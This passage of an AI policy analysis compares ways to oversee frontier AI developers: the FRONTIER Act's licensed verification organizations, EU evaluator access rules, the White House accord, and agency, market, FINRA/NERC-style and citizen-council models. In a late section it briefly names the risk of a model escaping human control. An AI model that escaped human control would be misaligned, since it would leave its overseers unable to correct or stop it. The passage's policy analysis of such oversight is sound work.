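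The government would get the report at the same time as the company, so the company could not persuade the IVO to soften a finding after seeing the final version, though it could still argue with the IVO during the work. The IVO would also have to describe any important limits on its access. If a later discovery made an earlier approval unsafe, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

Under the bill, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could temporarily suspend the model's development or use. A company that disobeyed the suspension could owe up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully did so could go to prison for up to ten years. Ordinary violations of the audit and assessment rules would carry penalties of up to $1 million each, with each day counted as a separate violation. A company that refused access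 for a month could therefore owe about $30 million, ten times the largest single penalty in Illinois.

IVOs would have to show the Commerce Department that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. They could lose their licences if a model they had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the company had ignored their warnings about the problem. The department could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as engineering colleges rechecked the pollution readings in Gujarat. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were.

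The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries that resulted from an IVO's wilful misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the rules would be protected. Without some protection, few organizations might accept the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But with little threat of damages, an IVO's main incentive to stay honest would be the fear of losing its licence.

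The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write its regulations. Large developers would have to hire a compliance auditor within a year of that date. They would also have to hire an IVO, starting one year after the department licensed the first one able to take on a client. If no organization qualified, the assessments would never start, and if officials were slow to approve one, they would be delayed.

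The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new obligations on developers for auditing, safety disclosure and incident reporting. Illinois would probably lose its mandatory audit. California's two laws might largely stay in force, because one is voluntary and the other regulates auditors rather than developers. States could still enforce the federal rules in court if their attorneys general signed up to do so.

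The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. HB9925 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

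### Europe: outside tests of the model

The EU's AI Act took effect for general-purpose models in August 2025. A month earlier, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

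| Question | EU code of practice |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer, which must justify its choice |
| Who pays? | The code leaves this open, but developers must give some evaluators free access after release |
| What may the evaluator see? | Enough of the model to test it properly, including versions with few safeguards |
| Whom does the evaluator tell? | The developer, which passes available reports to the EU's AI Office |
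| Who checks the evaluator? | The AI Office can question the developer's choice, but it does not license evaluators |

Before releasing a model of this kind, a developer that has signed the code must let qualified, independent evaluators test it. The evaluators need expertise in the danger they are testing for, suitable security and a commitment to protect confidential information. The code suggests that 20 working days is long enough for most evaluations, which is several times as long as outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

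A developer can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer has searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer little reason to help more of them enter the field.

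The code gives evaluators unusual protection after a model's release. Developers must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against researchers who test responsibly and publish their findings. They can normally delay publication for no more than 30 working days, so they have no veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's reviews.

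These provisions concern the model much more than the company. An evaluator could show that a model helps people build weapons and still not know whether its developer had followed its own release rules. Illinois does nearly the opposite, since its auditors will check the company's conduct but have no express right to test its models. A developer that operates in both places will need both model tests and company audits, and one organization may not have the skills to do both.

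Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is up to $600 million. The fine is for breaking the AI Act, not the code, so a developer that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, can try to prove its compliance in some other way. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so it does not have to rely on evaluators that developers choose.

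### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to deadlines for putting the accord into practice: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI earlier that year.

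| Deadline | What the companies have agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for their internal controls |

The companies therefore have four weeks from the announcement to find an auditor, and the auditor will start work before the minimum standards are due. The auditor could help a company write its standards, but would then be checking its own advice, which AB 1405 will forbid in California from 2029. A company could avoid this by asking one firm to advise on the standards and another to audit them.

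Critics object that the accord does not define independence or the qualifications an auditor needs. A company could hire a consulting firm that already advises it, or a firm that can check paperwork but has never tested a frontier model. One of these critics sells AI assessments and would gain business from stricter requirements. The criticism is still sound, because every other scheme described here at least tries to set conditions for the outsiders who do the work.

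There is still a good case for starting with voluntary audits. The accord could put auditors inside six companies a year before Illinois requires any audit, and perhaps several years before Congress does. Companies and auditors would learn how much access an audit needs, how long it takes and which confidentiality terms work. Legislators could then copy the arrangements that succeeded. Participants in a voluntary scheme can also correct a mistake in weeks, while Illinois would have to amend its law.

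But under the accord, a company that dislikes its first audit can choose a gentler auditor or stop commissioning audits. The accord has no penalties comparable to those in Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but it would have to decide to bring a case. A promise to hire an "external auditor" is also easy to keep if nobody has defined the term.

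The companies could answer much of the criticism by publishing their contracts with the auditors, apart from any security details. Readers could then see what the auditor may examine, whether the company can block a report, and what happens to the fee if the two sides have a dispute. The contracts could also matter in Illinois. The state can accept federal guidance in place of its own Act only if that guidance requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, so a voluntary promise with no test of independence would not qualify.

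## Should the overseer be a public agency, a licensed market or an industry body?

Six companies will hire auditors under the White House accord, but it does not require anyone to license those auditors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories accepted that Congress might later turn their promises into law. Congress would then have to decide who has the final say on whether a model is safe enough.

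Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of three leading AI developers disagree about who should oversee the industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the FAA, with power to block a model from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a version of FINRA, which brokerages fund and the government supervises. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Others want licensed private verifiers to compete for the work.

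### A public agency

Anthropic (2026) published a detailed plan for an agency in June. "Self-assessment is not enough," the company wrote. Large developers would have to hire an independent evaluator, and the agency could step in if:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports;
- the evaluator was biased or unqualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

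The agency could then fine the developer, forbid new releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

A private body can do these things only if a government delegates the power to it. Voters can also remove the politicians in charge of an agency, but they have no such control over a private regulator. In *Financial Crises Teach Us...* (2026), Graham Steele uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulation can be part of AI policy but never all of it.

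David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, mocked Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answered that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. A more serious objection is that the government lacks the staff. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detect the risks of frontier models or judge developers' precautions (Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026)). The director of the government's AI testing centre resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic, as Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). An agency that turns away people with experience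 at a leading developer will struggle to hire people who know how these companies work.

An agency could also misuse its power. Mark Thomas points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that any agency would be under political control, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

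Anthropic's suggestions for preventing abuse include a law that lets the agency act only in the four situations above and makes it ask a court to impose any penalty. But the agency might then have no grounds to act if its own experts spotted a danger that the developer and the evaluator had both missed. Anthropic also wants the government to become able to do the evaluations itself, which would remove this problem but require far more staff.

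### A market of licensed verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements, and that industry standards leave decisions about values to people nobody elected. They propose that the government decide what outcome it wants and license several private regulators, and each company would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete to find better or cheaper ways to achieve the outcome, and any that failed to achieve it would lose their licences.

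Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs), sponsored California's SB 813, a bill based on a similar idea (Fathom 2026). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares an IVO's work to a crash test: the IVO should examine the model with its own tools, not merely confirm that the developer kept its promises. A new firm with a better test could enter the market without waiting for a committee to approve its method.

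Developers may choose the most lenient verifier, but the threat of losing a licence should discourage leniency. Suppose a lenient report would win a verifier a client worth $10 million, but losing its licence would cost it $60 million in business from its other clients. Leniency would then pay only if the chance of losing the licence was below one in six.

That calculation assumes that the government can tell when a verifier has been lenient. Hadfield and Clark's examples include road safety and consumers' access to credit, where the government can count thousands of crashes or loans. AI catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose a strict verifier's clients each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a lenient verifier's clients each have a 1 in 100 chance. If each verifier had three clients for five years, the chance of no catastrophes would be 98.5 per cent for the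 strict one and 86 per cent for the lenient one, so the government usually could not tell them apart by their results.

The government would have to look for earlier signs, such as near misses or flaws that a verifier had overlooked. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), Thomas objects that the government would need its own tests to do this and would repeat the verifiers' work. It might not have to repeat much, since the researchers in Gujarat rechecked only a fifth of the pollution readings. The government could also give verifiers a model with a known flaw to see who found it.

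How the government pays verifiers would matter too. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of such a market, compares two incentives. A bounty for catching unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies learn to behave just well enough to match the verifiers' effort, which leaves verifiers little reason to improve their methods. It works better to pay verifiers regularly and withhold the money if they miss something they should have caught, though the government would still have to discover what they had missed.

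Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. This would stop developers from shopping around, but it would also remove much of the market, because evaluators would compete for the government's approval instead of for customers. Fathom accepts part of this point. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and says competition fits more naturally where verification is voluntary.

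A verifier can also do honest work that achieves little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Should verification protect a company from lawsuits?

A company that can avoid verification needs a reason to volunteer, and some supporters of IVOs propose protecting it from lawsuits. Thomas describes a version where a company joins a private governing body that the government has certified. If one member's lapse causes the government to withdraw the certificate, every member loses its protection, so careful companies have reason to avoid bodies with reckless members. But the government might hesitate to withdraw a certificate if that would also punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

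Protection could also make a company less careful. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point, preventing $50 million of harm on average.

| Legal effect of verification | Chance that victims win | Expected damages the safeguard saves | Does the safeguard pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 per cent | $30 million | Yes |
| Courts presume that the company took reasonable care | 20 per cent | $10 million | No |
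| Complete immunity | 0 per cent | $0 | No |

With either kind of protection, a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy the safeguard unless the verifier required it, so the public would rely on the verifier to think of every worthwhile precaution.

Anthropic opposes a liability shield, though it would benefit from one. It argues that complying with a federal system should not give a company immunity, a safe harbour or even a legal presumption in its favour. Supporters can reply that lawsuits are already a weak deterrent to catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Thomas makes the same point about bankruptcy, but uses it to argue for rules that apply before a release. Lawsuits work much better for smaller harms to people and property. For these harms, Fathom wants verification to be voluntary, with "legal clarity" as one of the rewards. A generous shield would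 therefore weaken lawsuits where they are most useful.

Under California's compromise, a court may consider an audit but need not accept it as proof of care. This avoids most of this problem but also gives companies less reason to take part.

### Private auditors under a public supervisor

Brundage and colleagues also want private organizations to inspect developers, but under closer public supervision than a market of competing regulators would provide. They argue that with private auditors, the public would not have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. Their proposed "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would check these auditors' work.

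Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, says the body overseeing auditors could offer "better-than-government salaries" and still be accountable to elected officials. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. He also wants legal protection for auditors who report findings a company does not want to hear. Protecting auditors is easier to justify than protecting developers because it encourages disclosure. He doubts that government approval before each release would often be right for AI, so he would give officials less power than Amodei would.

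The PCAOB has not eliminated bad audits, and its budget has proved vulnerable to politics. Brundage could answer that the public knows about bad audits only because someone inspected the auditors.

The people making these proposals are closely connected. Fathom helps fund AVERI, Hadfield advises it, and Bri Treece of Fathom is both an adviser and a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their agreement on private inspection is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

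### FINRA and NERC

Thomas wants developers to write and enforce rules together while a government agency supervises them. A company that spends longer on safety tests loses customers to rivals that release their models sooner. If every developer had to follow the same rules, a careful company would lose far fewer. An industry body could also pay market wages, which Thomas puts at roughly $1 million a year for top AI engineers.

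Hassabis's version would begin with voluntary tests up to 30 days before a release and could later become compulsory. The chief executive of Microsoft endorsed it, and Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. The Trump administration was considering a similar plan by July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory.

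FINRA and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes rules for the power grid, show how such bodies work.

| | FINRA | NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Brokerages must belong to it to trade securities, and it can fine or expel them | Its standards are compulsory once the federal energy regulator approves them |
| Members | More than 3,000 brokerages | Membership is voluntary, but the standards bind companies that own, operate or use the main grid |
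| Money | Industry fees, which support a budget of $1.3 billion | Fees based on electricity use, which customers ultimately pay |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent trustees and the chief executive |
| Supervisor | The SEC | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) |

FINRA can act quickly. Its minor rule changes take effect when it publishes them, though the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Larger changes often take a few months, while Europe's committee on AI standards took more than three years to produce its first harmonised standard.

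FINRA's record on protecting investors is mixed. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for the stocks of many large companies. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC censured FINRA's predecessor in 1996 for failing to police the dealers, and reforms gave the public more seats on its board. FINRA has now asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

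FINRA, like the SEC, also failed to catch Bernie Madoff's enormous fraud. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. When FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", it labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

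Electricity companies founded NERC in 1968 after a large blackout, and its rules were voluntary for decades. In August 2003 another blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that the Ohio company where it began had broken several of NERC's rules. Congress made the rules enforceable in 2005.

Since then, NERC has acted faster when its supervisor, FERC, insisted than when the industry had a choice. In 2014, after gunmen damaged a substation in California, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physical security, and NERC met the deadline. But after a freeze shut down power plants in Texas in 2011, NERC issued only voluntary guidance on preparing for cold weather. In February 2021 another freeze left more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses without power, and more than 200 people died. Frozen gas wells and pipelines, which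 NERC does not regulate, also contributed to the outages. NERC's first compulsory standard on cold-weather preparation took effect in 2023.

### Could an AI version stay independent?

Thomas would let the supervisor write a rule itself if the industry body failed to produce a good one by a deadline. This would help prevent delays like the one in Texas. He would also charge suppliers of computing power rather than developers, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three.

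Another of Thomas's proposals could undo this protection, because it would require new independent governors to win majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom both sides respect, but the developers could use this rule to reject every candidate they thought too strict. They would coordinate easily, since the body might have only a dozen members.

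FINRA's legal position is also uncertain. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in a pending case that people who enforce federal law must be properly appointed government officers, which FINRA's staff are not. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) applies the same argument to a similar regulator for AI. A federal appeals court has already found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

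Closer government supervision would help with some of these objections, but it would bring back the delays that an industry body is supposed to avoid. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC gradually took control of brokers' self-regulation through such supervision. For AI, Cato proposes several smaller private bodies. One for cyberattacks could answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. These bodies would test models, and the government would make or promptly review any decision to punish a company or block a release. But a general-purpose model might need approval from several bodies, and no existing agency is an obvious fit for the risk that a model escapes human control. Cato would leave questions that cross these boundaries to the government's AI testing centre.

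### A body governed by affected people

Most proposals give the public a minority of seats or include a few experts independent of the industry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, want seats reserved for public interest groups and allied governments. They argue that people won't trust a body that tests only for the dangers companies and security agencies fear and ignores privacy, jobs and inequality.

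A collecting society goes further by letting the people it represents elect its leaders. Those voters are easy to identify because they own registered works, whereas almost everyone could claim to be affected by AI. An open election for an AI overseer's board might attract only people with strong views, and companies could recruit voters, as the steel producers did. Existing organizations of patients, teachers or workers could appoint board members instead, though someone would have to decide which organizations qualified.

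A council in Alaska shows that this can work on a local scale. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, residents formed the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council. Towns, fishing groups, Alaska Native organizations and others appoint its board. Under a contract, Alyeska, the company that runs the oil terminal, gives the council yearly funding and access to the site for as long as oil flows through the pipeline. The council has its own staff and hires scientists to check the company's plans, so its board members do not need to be oil engineers. The council's main limitation is that it can only advise.

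An AI council could hire auditors in the same way. Thomas himself says that governors need judgement and political skill more than scientific fame, which weakens the argument for excluding ordinary people. But the residents of Prince William Sound share a coastline and a fear of oil spills, whereas authors and hospital patients might want an AI council to investigate quite different things. A council that tried to satisfy everyone could spread its money too thinly to investigate any danger well.

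### Where the views part

**Can the government hire the expertise?** Thomas admits that Congress could let an agency pay market salaries, but says it has never given a regulator all the freedom that self-regulatory bodies have. Congress did put the PCAOB outside the civil service, and the PCAOB's chair earned more than $670,000 before the recent cuts. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government and is among the best evaluators in the world. Governments can therefore hire good people for as long as politicians allow it. An agency that only checked auditors would need fewer experts, though the FAA's experience with Boeing shows the danger of having too few to understand the work they check.

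Evidence from other industries mostly suggests that competition makes verifiers more lenient. New York garages passed more cars when they had competitors nearby, and auditors in Gujarat became more honest when factories could no longer choose them. But those inspectors all performed similar tests, so neither example shows whether competition produces better methods, as Hadfield and Clark hope. An overseer could keep that possible benefit by paying rival teams to find flaws in the same model and having someone other than the developer choose the teams.

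**Will companies tell their peers more than they tell the state?** Nuclear operators let engineers from other power companies inspect their plants, and pilots report mistakes more willingly to NASA than to the agency that can punish them. AI developers have reason to fear officials, who could block a model or classify what they learn about it. But unlike nuclear operators, developers compete directly with one another, so they have at least as much reason to keep secrets from their peers. Thomas proposes that developers lend employees to the committees that write the rules, while permanent staff carry out the inspections. But if those inspectors could punish companies, developers might be as guarded with them as with a government agency. Developers, like pilots, would probably speak most freely to a separate body that could not punish them, but that body would depend on their goodwill unless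 the law gave it a right of access.
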